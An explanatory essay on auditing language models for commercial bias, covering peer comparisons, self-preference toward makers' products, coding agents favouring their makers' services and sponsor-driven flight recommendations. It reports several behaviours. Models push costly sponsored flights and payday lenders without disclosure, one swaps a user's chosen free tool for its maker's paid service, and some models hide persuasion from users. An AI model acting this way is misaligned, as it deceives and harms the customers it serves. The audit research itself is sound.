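Auditors can use other companies' models to estimate what honest training would have produced. Parikh's census collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the replies. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and Toyota made up 94% for car brands. If nearly every model recommends Brooks shoes and one keeps recommending a little-known shoe made by its developer's business partner, the exception deserves an explanation.

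Comparing a suspect model with honest ones works best when the difference is large. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. If the standard deviation between honest models is 10 points, a suspect would need to be about 20 points above the average to look unusual. An auditor searching all 420 brands would need a gap of nearly 40 points to limit false alarms. A tilt of five points couldn't be distinguished from the normal variation between models, and asking each model more questions wouldn't reduce that variation.

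A seller with products in many categories would be easier to catch. The auditor could average the suspect's departures across all of them, because honest departures should partly cancel out while a planted tilt would always point the same way. With the same 10-point spread, finding an average tilt of five points with 80% power would take about

(2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31 categories

This assumes that honest departures in different categories are independent. It also requires a seller with an unusually broad range of products.

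Some clear departures from the usual answer have no commercial explanation. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times Parikh asked it to name a cheese, where other models usually say cheddar, and nobody is likely to have planted a preference for gouda. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to choose the same alternative. When asked simply for a brand, models that didn't say Nike said Apple 89% of the time. A departure towards the usual runner-up is therefore weaker evidence of planting than one towards a brand that other models hardly ever mention.

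The reference models aren't independent either. Parikh found that models from the same family shared more rare answers than their general tendencies would predict. An auditor should exclude the audited model's close relatives from the average, and avoid giving one company extra weight just because it has released many models.

### When the whole group shares a bias

Agreement between competitors doesn't make their shared preference neutral. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built a test called ChoiceEval from questions that different kinds of shopper and traveller might ask. They put 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer. To compare American and Asian brands, they calculated

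log((US recommendations + 0.5) / (Asian recommendations + 0.5))

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. A score of zero means equal numbers of American and Asian recommendations, and a score of 2 means roughly seven American recommendations for each Asian one.

GPT and Gemini favoured American options in most categories, and DeepSeek generally did so less strongly. For running shoes, however, DeepSeek favoured American brands over Asian ones more than either American model did, scoring 2.21 compared with 1.98 for GPT and 1.91 for Gemini, so home-country preference does not fully explain the pattern. A score of 2.21 corresponds to about nine American recommendations for each Asian one. Rienecker and colleagues suggest that the dominance of English-language, American-centred training text is a likely cause. If so, comparing a Chinese model with an American one would not remove the bias.

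They also checked the recommendations against market data. Of the ten largest footwear brands, four were American, three European and three Asian, while the models mostly recommended American brands. That is a reason to suspect a bias, but a count of companies doesn't account for how much each one sells or how good its running shoes are. For weekend trips, they compared the models' choices with the cities that receive the most international visitors, which may not be the best places for a weekend away. An outside benchmark can reveal a bias that every model shares, but only if the benchmark measures what the user wants.

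Shared judges could create a similar problem for a single brand. Suppose a judge that favours brand X helps to train eight of an auditor's ten reference models and raises their recommendation rate for X from 30% to 35%, which brings the reference average to 34%. A suspect model with a planted tilt to 35% is then only one point above the average, while a model with no tilt, at 30%, looks biased against X.

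The evidence for this scenario is still thin. Tulu moved towards its judge's brands, but the OLMo results did not support the same explanation, and Magistrali and colleagues used copies of one small model as judge and student. Even so, if an auditor found that many models favoured the same brands, the companies that trained them might not know. The auditor would need to find out which judges the companies used and who controlled them.

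### Departures with a good reason

A model that favours brand X when other models do not may have information about X's latest shoe that the others lack. The auditor can test this by giving every model the same current product information. If the other models then favour X too, missing information probably explains the original difference. If the first model is still the only one that favours X, that explanation becomes less likely.

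The products in this test should be close in quality. Chu and Hou found that ratings, prices and review counts explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings when those details varied widely, while brand explained only 1.2%. Brand mattered most among middling products. A clear difference in quality could therefore hide a planted preference that mainly affects choices between similar products.

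Product information can also lead one model to favour a particular seller more than other models do. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite product titles using the facts available about each product. Across categories, this raised those products' average share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor who saw only the purchases might conclude that someone had trained GPT-4.1 to favour that mousepad, when only its title had changed. Rewriting all the titles in the same plain style and repeating the comparison would help separate the two explanations.

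## AI models that rank their makers' products

As far as anyone knows, no company with a stake in Brooks trained the models that recommend its shoes, but companies that train AI models also sell AI products. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude, the company's own assistant, in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

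A gap of 77 points is far larger than the usual variation between models, and it benefits the company that controlled the training. But companies' other products gained no such advantage. Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, although search advertising is Google's largest business. A Google model's choice of a Pixel smartphone is also weak evidence of favouritism, because the Pixel was the most common final pick for a smartphone across all 102 models.

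The 92% also doesn't show that the advice was bad. Claude might be the best assistant, in which case the other companies' models are giving poor recommendations. To find out, an auditor needs some measure of how good the assistants are.

### Rankings compared with benchmark results

*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own companies and competitors against results from performance benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. All three companies' models showed this bias, but its size varied substantially and was largest in OpenAI's models.

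The 0.2 is a residual, the part of a ranking that the benchmarks don't explain. In a simplified example with invented numbers, companies A, B and C each sell one product, and each company's model ranks all three products ten times.

| Model | Benchmark position of its maker's product | Average position the model gives it | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's model | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B's model | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
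| C's model | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

B's model puts B's product first four times and second six times, for an average position of 1.6. The benchmark position is 2, so the residual is 0.4. The average residual across the three companies is 0.2.

A's model might be just as biased as B's. A's product already leads the benchmark, so A's model can't rank it any higher. The residual is therefore zero even if the model would put that product first regardless of quality. Asking about several subjects reduces this problem, because a product that leads in mathematics may trail in coding.

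An average gain of 0.2 positions is the same as moving up one place in one ranking out of five. If the product moves from second to first, and users take the top recommendation, its share of recommendations rises by 20 percentage points, four times the tilt of the imaginary shopping agent. If it moves from fifth to fourth, the maker may gain no customers. An auditor who wants to know how much the bias benefits the maker should also count how often each product comes first.

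A residual of this size is easy to detect. If a product is equally likely to land in any of three positions, its position has a variance of 2/3, and detecting an average shift of 0.2 with 80% power takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/3) / 0.2² ≈ 130 rankings

This assumes that the rankings are independent and that the benchmark position is exactly right. The second assumption is much harder to defend.

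### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks of ability omit price, writing style and reliability, among other things that users care about. Call the position a product deserves when everything counts its fair position. The residual is then the sum of two parts:

(benchmark − given) = (benchmark − fair) + (fair − given)

The first part comes from what the benchmark omits, and the second is favouritism. An auditor observes only their sum.

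| Maker's product | Benchmark position | Fair position | Position given by the maker's model | Residual | Favouritism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much cheaper than its rivals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Often unavailable | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the benchmark ignores price, which makes an unbiased model appear biased. The model in the second row is biased, but this doesn't show because its favouritism exactly offsets the error from not counting outages.

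Omitted quality is a less convincing explanation because all three companies showed a positive residual. When three products share three positions, one can move up only if another moves down, so if the benchmark places A's product one position too low, it must place the other two too high by a total of one position. These errors cancel out when the auditor averages the three residuals, provided that all three models would give the same ranking if none favored its maker. The cancellation fails if the list includes other companies' products, because the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could then all deserve higher positions at the expense of, say, Meta's.

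It also fails if the models have different information about the products. OpenAI's model may have been trained on more of OpenAI's documentation, and Google's model on more of Google's. Each could then rank its maker's product higher even without a bias toward its maker, because its training data covered strengths that the other models' data did not.

The cancellation also doesn't explain why OpenAI's residual was the largest. Its models may be the most biased, or its products may have more merits that benchmarks don't measure. An auditor could check whether Anthropic's and Google's models also rank OpenAI's products above their benchmark position. If they do, fame or a quality the benchmarks omit probably explains part of OpenAI's residual.

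*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) uses competitors' opinions in this way for models that grade one another's output. It takes the position a model gives itself and subtracts the average position its peers give it. This needs no outside benchmark, but it can exaggerate the bias because the peers may favour themselves too. Suppose three products are equally good, so each deserves an average position of 2, and every model puts its maker's product first and ranks the other two in random order. Each model ranks its maker's product one position too high, but the measured gap is 1.5 because its peers give that product an average position of 2.5.

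### Identical proposals with different names

An auditor can avoid measuring quality by giving the products identical descriptions. *LLMs Play Favorites*, a 2026 blog post by Pinkowish, describes an imaginary company called Felloak that needs a supplier of AI models. A language model acts as its procurement assistant and must choose among proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The proposals list the same prices, speeds and benchmark scores and differ only in the vendor's name. Pinkowish tested four models in more than 5,000 runs, including some on variations of this set-up.

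Both OpenAI models in the test, GPT-5.4 mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b, strongly favoured OpenAI, even when the prompt did not mention who had made them. Pinkowish rotated the order of the proposals, so order can't explain this preference. GPT-5.4 mini chose whichever vendor came last in 40% of runs and the one in second place in only 12%, while an unbiased choice among four vendors would pick each 25% of the time. Without the rotation, a vendor that always came last would have appeared to be favoured by 15 percentage points.

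Some of a vendor name's influence on the choice is legitimate, because an experienced buyer knows which vendors have had outages, which answer support calls and which will probably still be in business in five years. The buyer might also doubt that a vendor with weak past products could match the others' scores. A name swap attaches every name to the same invented proposal, so a model that uses what it knows about the vendors looks biased.

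Comparing several companies' models on the same swap separates some of this knowledge from favouritism. Suppose OpenAI's models choose OpenAI in 45% of runs and other companies' models choose it in 35%, where chance is 25%. All the models then favour OpenAI by at least ten points, which could reflect its reputation. OpenAI's own models favour it by another ten, which could come from favouritism or from better knowledge of OpenAI's products.

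Pinkowish also designed a test that makes one vendor clearly worse. All four proposals contain the same polite statement, but one adds that the vendor keeps customers' data indefinitely and may share it with third parties. That vendor is the worst choice unless its name makes up for the privacy risk. If OpenAI's models accepted this clause in OpenAI's proposal but not in the others, while other companies' models rejected it in every proposal, reputation would be a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's models preferring OpenAI.

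Models don't always favour their makers in a name swap. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, had three open models review short programs and decide whether to accept each one or test it first. Only the label naming the code's author changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient when the label named an OpenAI model. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was harshest when the label named a model from its own family and most lenient when it named one of Anthropic's. Qwen's probability of accepting code was 19 percentage points higher when the code was labelled as Claude Opus 4.6's than when it had no label.

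Labels with invented names raised Qwen's probability of accepting the code by about 8 points when the instructions were in English, but lowered it by about 2 points when they were in Polish. An auditor should therefore run a name swap in the language that customers use.

### Telling a model that another company made it

An auditor can change how the model identifies itself instead of changing the product's name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this method by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and had it write either its own name or a competitor's after each one. On the ChatGPT website, it matched its own name with good words and the competitor's with bad ones at least 90% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs use the model directly, it did so 51% to 53% of the time, about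 the rate expected by chance.

The likely reason was the system prompt. The website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the API supplies no identity. Without one, GPT-4o answered the question "Which version of Claude are you?" with Claude 2.0. When Lehr and colleagues added one line saying that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When the line said Gemini or Claude instead, GPT-4o favoured that name in more than 99% of its answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly followed the same pattern, although telling it that it was ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini without reversing it.

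The preference extended to the companies and affected more practical judgments. In one test, the model rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. The chatbot ran on either GPT or Gemini, and the model being tested believed that it was one or the other. These ratings make it possible to separate a model's opinion of a brand from the effect of its assigned identity. Let b be how much higher the model rates its real maker's chatbot regardless of identity, and let s be the boost it gives to whichever chatbot matches its assigned identity. Then

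gap when told the truth = b + s

gap when told it is the rival = b − s

| Model | Gap when told the truth | Gap when told it is the rival | Brand effect (b) | Identity effect (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +0.15 | −0.55 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.06 | −0.33 | −0.19 | 0.14 |

If the identity effect is equally strong in both directions, each model rated the other company's chatbot slightly higher once the identity effect is removed. An ordinary name swap would have shown a small preference for GPT in GPT-4o and none for Gemini in Gemini, because the brand effect partly hides the identity effect in GPT-4o and wholly hides it in Gemini.

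In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which included evaluations of job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. Most differences were less than a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings varied so little that these shifts would often decide a close choice. Lehr and colleagues estimated that the response patterns favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time.

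This design isolates the effect of identity better than a name swap because it tests the same model, with the same knowledge, under both identities. Knowing more about OpenAI can't explain why GPT-4o prefers Gemini when told that it is Gemini. Lehr and colleagues also told models that they were Kingo, a fictional AI model. The models then favoured Kingo and its fictional maker, Ramp AI, a preference that nobody could have planted to sell a product.

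The models might only have been playing the role they were assigned. Lehr and colleagues argue otherwise, noting that instructions to be neutral and unbiased reduced the 65.6% only to 64.9%. This result isn't conclusive, since models may follow such a general instruction poorly whatever the source of the bias. The distinction hardly matters to a customer using a company's own app. The app normally tells the model its real identity, so either mechanism would favour the company's products.

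An identity cue also misses any preference that doesn't depend on identity. If someone trained GPT-4o to favour OpenAI whatever identity it was given, the preference would appear in b. This might explain why Pinkowish found that OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI without an identity in the prompt. But those newer models may instead have learned during training who made them, and leaving the name out of the prompt wouldn't remove that identity. A planted preference for a running shoe would also appear in b, so changing the model's identity wouldn't reveal it.

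### Choosing services in code

Coding assistants recommend products less visibly. A program that turns speech into text, for example, often relies on a service from Google, Amazon or another company, and the assistant has to choose one. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 coding prompts covering 30 kinds of application. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model used the providers. The index is zero when every provider gets equal use and approaches 1 when one of many providers gets all of it. The median was 0.80, which is the score when two of ten providers each get half the use.

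The models mostly favoured Google and Amazon, regardless of which company had made the model. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has no obvious reason to promote Google, so the popularity of Google's services in the training text is a more likely cause. The Gini index can't distinguish that cause from self-promotion, because it measures only how concentrated the choices are and ignores who made the model.

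Some models also replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for speech recognition. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. DeepSeek also often chose Google, so this single case can't show that Gemini switched services because Google is its maker, even though it looks like self-promotion.

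Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* by comparing ten models from companies that offer such services with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties to those services. For each of 20 programming scenarios, they took the rate at which a company's own model chose the company's services and subtracted the rate at which the three unaffiliated models chose them. This cancels out popularity that affects all the models equally.

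| Model | Excess use of its maker's services in single answers | Excess when working as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below zero | 16.3 points |

The count for OpenAI's models includes the services of its partner, Microsoft. Six of the ten models significantly favoured their makers' services in single answers. The excess was usually larger when the models worked as agents, building ten-file projects with access to tools. An auditor should test each model separately, because models from the same maker can differ. Of the two Gemini models, one favoured Google's services in single answers more than any other model favoured its maker's, while the other used them less than the unaffiliated models did.

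Models often kept using the provider they chose first in a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google services 90.3% of the time in later files with unrelated tasks. Keeping to one provider can be sensible because it means fewer accounts and bills, but Catal and colleagues could also compare five models with unaffiliated models that had started with the same provider. Four of the five stayed with their maker 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did.

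A model may also write more reliable code for its maker's services because it has learned more about them. When Catal and colleagues listed the documented alternatives in the prompt, the bias did not consistently decrease. The models therefore probably did not simply overlook the alternatives, but they might still have been more familiar with how their makers' services work.

### Why none of this shows intent

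None of these results shows that a company meant its models to favour its own products, and Catal and colleagues say theirs should not be read as evidence of intent. The identity experiments offer an innocent explanation for at least some of the bias, since teaching a model its identity may be enough to make it favour its maker. Companies have an ordinary reason to teach this, because users ask assistants what they are. The lack of bias towards Google search and Chrome also fits this explanation better than a general plan to promote Google.

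A company could still exploit an effect it never planned, or notice one and leave it in place. The model's answers would be the same in all these cases.

Sometimes an auditor can trace a model's preference for its maker's products to instructions the company wrote, which an audit of the weights alone would miss. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested which company's AI model a coding agent would choose for a program that needed one. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's models more than 80% of the time. Through the API, without the tool's instructions, it chose them only 22% of the time and usually chose OpenAI's.

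Claude Code comes with "skills", which are instructions for particular jobs, including one for building programs with Anthropic's models. Claude cited this skill in its reasoning as a reason to choose Anthropic. It still chose Anthropic in 88% of runs when the prompt described OpenAI's product as faster and better documented, compared with 16% through the API. Its reasoning also included the suspicion that the benchmark figures in the prompt were there to push it toward OpenAI. The researchers had made up those figures, so ignoring them was not necessarily a sign of bias.

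Anthropic presumably included the skill on purpose. But the skill has an obvious use for developers who have already chosen Anthropic's models, and its description contains no instruction for Claude to choose them for everyone else. Showing that Anthropic also wanted the extra business would require internal records.

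## Flight assistants told to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 language models to act as assistants on a flight booking website and to favour the airlines that sponsored it. Eighteen of the models recommended an expensive sponsored flight over a much cheaper alternative more than half the time. Because the researchers wrote the instruction themselves, they knew its purpose without needing a company's internal records.

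### Sponsors drawn at random

Each trial had four steps:

1. The researchers drew three sponsors at random from a list of 23 airlines and named them in the system prompt. The prompt encouraged the model to favour these airlines but did not require it.
2. They showed the model two flights from New York to Mumbai on the same day. A sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and another airline's flight cost $500 to $699.
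3. They added a customer's request, with details that suggested wealth (a neurosurgeon visiting friends) or a lack of it (a warehouse worker whose family needed urgent help).
4. The model recommended one of the flights.

Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, though the midpoints of the two price ranges suggest it usually cost more than twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning level. Most models had four combinations, so their overall rates have a margin of error of at most about 5 points.

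| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Among the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, an average of 65% across the models did not disclose the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or schedules, so an auditor who only checked facts would have found nothing wrong.

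Claude recommended sponsors the least, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the flight the customer wanted, while Grok did so about 95% of the time. An auditor who counted only undisclosed sponsorships would rank Claude worst of these five models and Grok best.

### Why the cause is clear

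Sponsors were assigned at random, so the airlines' own merits can't explain the results. A model might favour Emirates over EgyptAir, but each was equally likely to be the sponsor. If both flights had cost the same, a model that ignored sponsorship would have chosen the sponsored one in half the trials on average, even if it favoured some airlines. The sponsored flight always cost at least $500 more, so a model that ignored sponsorship and chose flights to save customers money would have picked it much less than half the time.

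Grok's 83% is therefore very hard to explain without the instruction. The cause of Claude's 28% is less clear, because the experiment didn't test the same flights and prices without the instruction to favour sponsors. Some models may recommend more expensive flights to a neurosurgeon anyway. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off customers and 49% of the others. Repeating the trials without the instruction would show how much the instruction raised each figure.

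It is just as clear who benefits and what they intend. The booking site earns a commission on sponsored tickets, and its system prompt states what the site wants. Customers see neither the commission nor the prompt. But whoever runs the site can delete one sentence from the prompt and measure what changes, which is the comparison in Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence. They could not make this comparison by editing the prompt if someone had trained the preference into the model's weights.

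### Dominated choices and near-ties

The high price of the sponsored flights is evidence of another kind. Option b dominates option a if

q_j(b) ≥ q_j(a) for every attribute j, and q_j(b) > q_j(a) for at least one

Here q_j is an option's score on attribute j, and a lower price counts as a higher score. Recommending a over b is then a dominated choice. An auditor can recognise one from a single answer, without an untampered copy of the model or its base model. Models also make such choices by mistake, so the auditor should check whether the choices repeatedly favour the same seller.

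The sponsored flights were nearly dominated choices, but some reached Mumbai sooner. Arrival times on the list differ by up to two and a quarter hours, and a busy lawyer might pay $500 to arrive earlier. However, the sponsored flight was as likely to be the slower one, so speed can't justify recommending it in most trials.

A planted tilt doesn't have to produce any dominated choices. The tilted shopping agent could get its extra five points entirely from questions where brand X and a rival are about equally good:

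| Quality of X's shoe | Share of questions | Twin recommends X | Tilted agent recommends X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly the best | 25% | Always | Always |
| Level with a rival | 10% | Half the time | Always |
| Worse than another shoe | 65% | Never | Never |
| All questions | 100% | 30% | 35% |

A search for dominated choices would find none here, however many questions the auditor asked. Customers lose nothing that the auditor can measure, but X's rivals lose sales. If the auditor could identify the near-ties, about a dozen questions to each model would probably reveal the bias towards X. The auditor would still need the twin for comparison, because well-known brands tend to win ties even when nobody has planted a preference.

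Drug advertisements had a similar effect when researchers at Mount Sinai showed them to 12 AI models (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The researchers gave the models 33 clinical cases, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled ad. The ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

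Many of these shifts were between clinically appropriate treatments, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of clearly worse drugs. Looking for bad advice would therefore have missed much of the effect. Comparing about 240 answers with the ad to about 240 without it is enough to detect a difference of that size. The models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of the written answers the researchers checked.

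A seller can also influence the choice before the assistant recommends anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had an assistant ask a simulated shopper one question about two products. A second model, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then used the shopper's answer to choose a product. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's main strength and leave out the rival's, the second model chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale, had no effect.

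Each of the two products was better than the other on one attribute. A judge model rated all 20 recommendations it checked as consistent with the shopper's answer. The test was small and artificial, with 40 cases built from one template, but it suggests that auditors should examine the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations.

### Asking for a comparison table

Customers can apparently protect themselves from the flight assistant by adding one sentence to their request. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI, then tried four additions to the customer's request.

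| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
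| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

Telling the open models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight worked almost as well without the table as with it, although the paper's title credits the table. Maier and colleagues did not test the table without that instruction, so it is unclear how much the table contributes.

The 46.9% figure also depends on which model read the replies and recorded the recommendation. GPT-4o recorded 46.9%, while two other models recorded 65% and 71% for the same replies. With the table request, all three recorded less than 2%, so it is much more certain that the request works than how large the original bias was.

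The replication also suggests that an auditor can infer little about the size of a payment from the size of a bias. When Maier and colleagues raised the site's commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of recommending sponsors changed by at most 7 points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The highest-paying sponsor therefore won't necessarily get the largest boost.

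Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. Wu and colleagues had also told models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model they tested except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000.

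The replication's count comes from a keyword search that would also flag a warning against payday loans. Maier and colleagues estimate from 30 replies that this affects fewer than 2% of cases, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate of 10%. They didn't try the table request on these users and argue that it wouldn't help, because someone who urgently needs rent money is in no position to compare offers. That seems plausible, but a table of interest rates might still put some borrowers off.

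These results don't show whether the request would work against a preference in the model's weights. It probably would for the flights, because the customer's rule determines the choice and the prices are in the prompt. Asking the model to disregard its instructions would probably help less, because the preference wouldn't come from an instruction. A general request for neutrality barely reduced the self-preference that Lehr and colleagues measured.

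Shoes are harder than flights because the model has to decide which shoes go into the table and how to rate their cushioning, and a planted preference could affect both. If two shoes cost the same, the model can't use the price rule to choose between them. The tilted agent could therefore produce a neutral-looking table and still recommend X in every near-tie. An owner could test this by giving the agent and its twin the same table request.

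### Whether users notice

Customers have to suspect a bias before they ask for a table. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for writing, planning and other tasks. For some of them, the chatbot worked products into its answers. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the participants shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" label said they hadn't noticed it. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it more credible and helpful than those who used it without ads, though each group had only about 30 members.

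In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger test in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so about 20% of people would pick one by chance.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
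| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Even with labels and a warning, the average score was only 35.1%. The labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

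Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect on choices, from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. A researcher with a list of the sponsored books could still easily detect the hidden version, since about 35 purchases would be enough to distinguish 40.7% from 20%. A shopper who makes one purchase and has no list couldn't detect it this way.

Salvi and colleagues also looked for harm by offering participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, so it is hard to argue from these results that the persuasion left them with books they didn't value.

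### Ads in current assistants

Assistants that now carry ads generally keep them separate from the answer. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026 to logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and by August had expanded to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads are labelled, are visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. The company selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads.

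Company documents that Qiu and Mei reviewed in May 2026 show that other companies handle ads differently. Microsoft places Copilot's ads below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation. Google can place ads above, below or, in some countries, within the AI summaries in its search results. Perplexity states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 50,000 prompts by SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, which found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

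OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence for its promise that ads don't influence answers, because Tang and Salvi's experiments suggest that most users wouldn't notice if they did.

An auditor could test part of the promise from outside, because OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The auditor could create many similar accounts, turn ads off in a random half and ask every account the same shopping questions. If ads don't affect the answers, the assistant should recommend the advertisers equally often in both halves. As with the tilted agent and its twin, about 1,370 answers from each half would be enough to detect a rise in the recommendation rate from 30% to 35%.

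That test would miss a preference for advertisers in the model's weights, because both halves would use the same model. To look for one, the auditor could follow a group of brands for months and compare those that start advertising with similar ones that don't:

effect = (advertisers after − advertisers before) − (others after − others before)

If advertisers rose from 30% to 36% of recommendations while the others rose from 30% to 32%, the estimated effect of advertising would be four percentage points. But companies often advertise when they have a new product, which might earn extra recommendations on its merits. The comparison would be fairer if an advertiser delayed its campaign in a randomly chosen set of product categories. OpenAI could help by letting an outside auditor check whether information about advertisers reaches the model that writes the answers or the data that trains it.

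As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test like this. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that an August audit of ChatGPT's ads used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, three of the researchers, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), also present it as a study of who sees the ads, which is a separate question from whether the answers change.

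The Mount Sinai experiment is the closest test so far, but the researchers put the ad into the text that the models read. Their result would apply to ChatGPT only if its model could also read the ads. ChatGPT's ads are visually separate from its answers, but that doesn't show whether the model can read them when it writes its next reply.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Wu and colleagues cite the commission's 2020 complaint against LendEDU, a loan comparison website, as an example of a ranking that looked objective but depended on undisclosed payments. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone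 or that any customer lost money.

A company might cite the book experiment to argue that disclosure doesn't matter to consumers, since labels didn't significantly change their choices. The commission could reply that some people gave up their books once they learned about the sponsorship. It would have an easier case against a company that had publicly promised its ads don't influence answers, because under the policy statement, express claims are presumed to matter to consumers.

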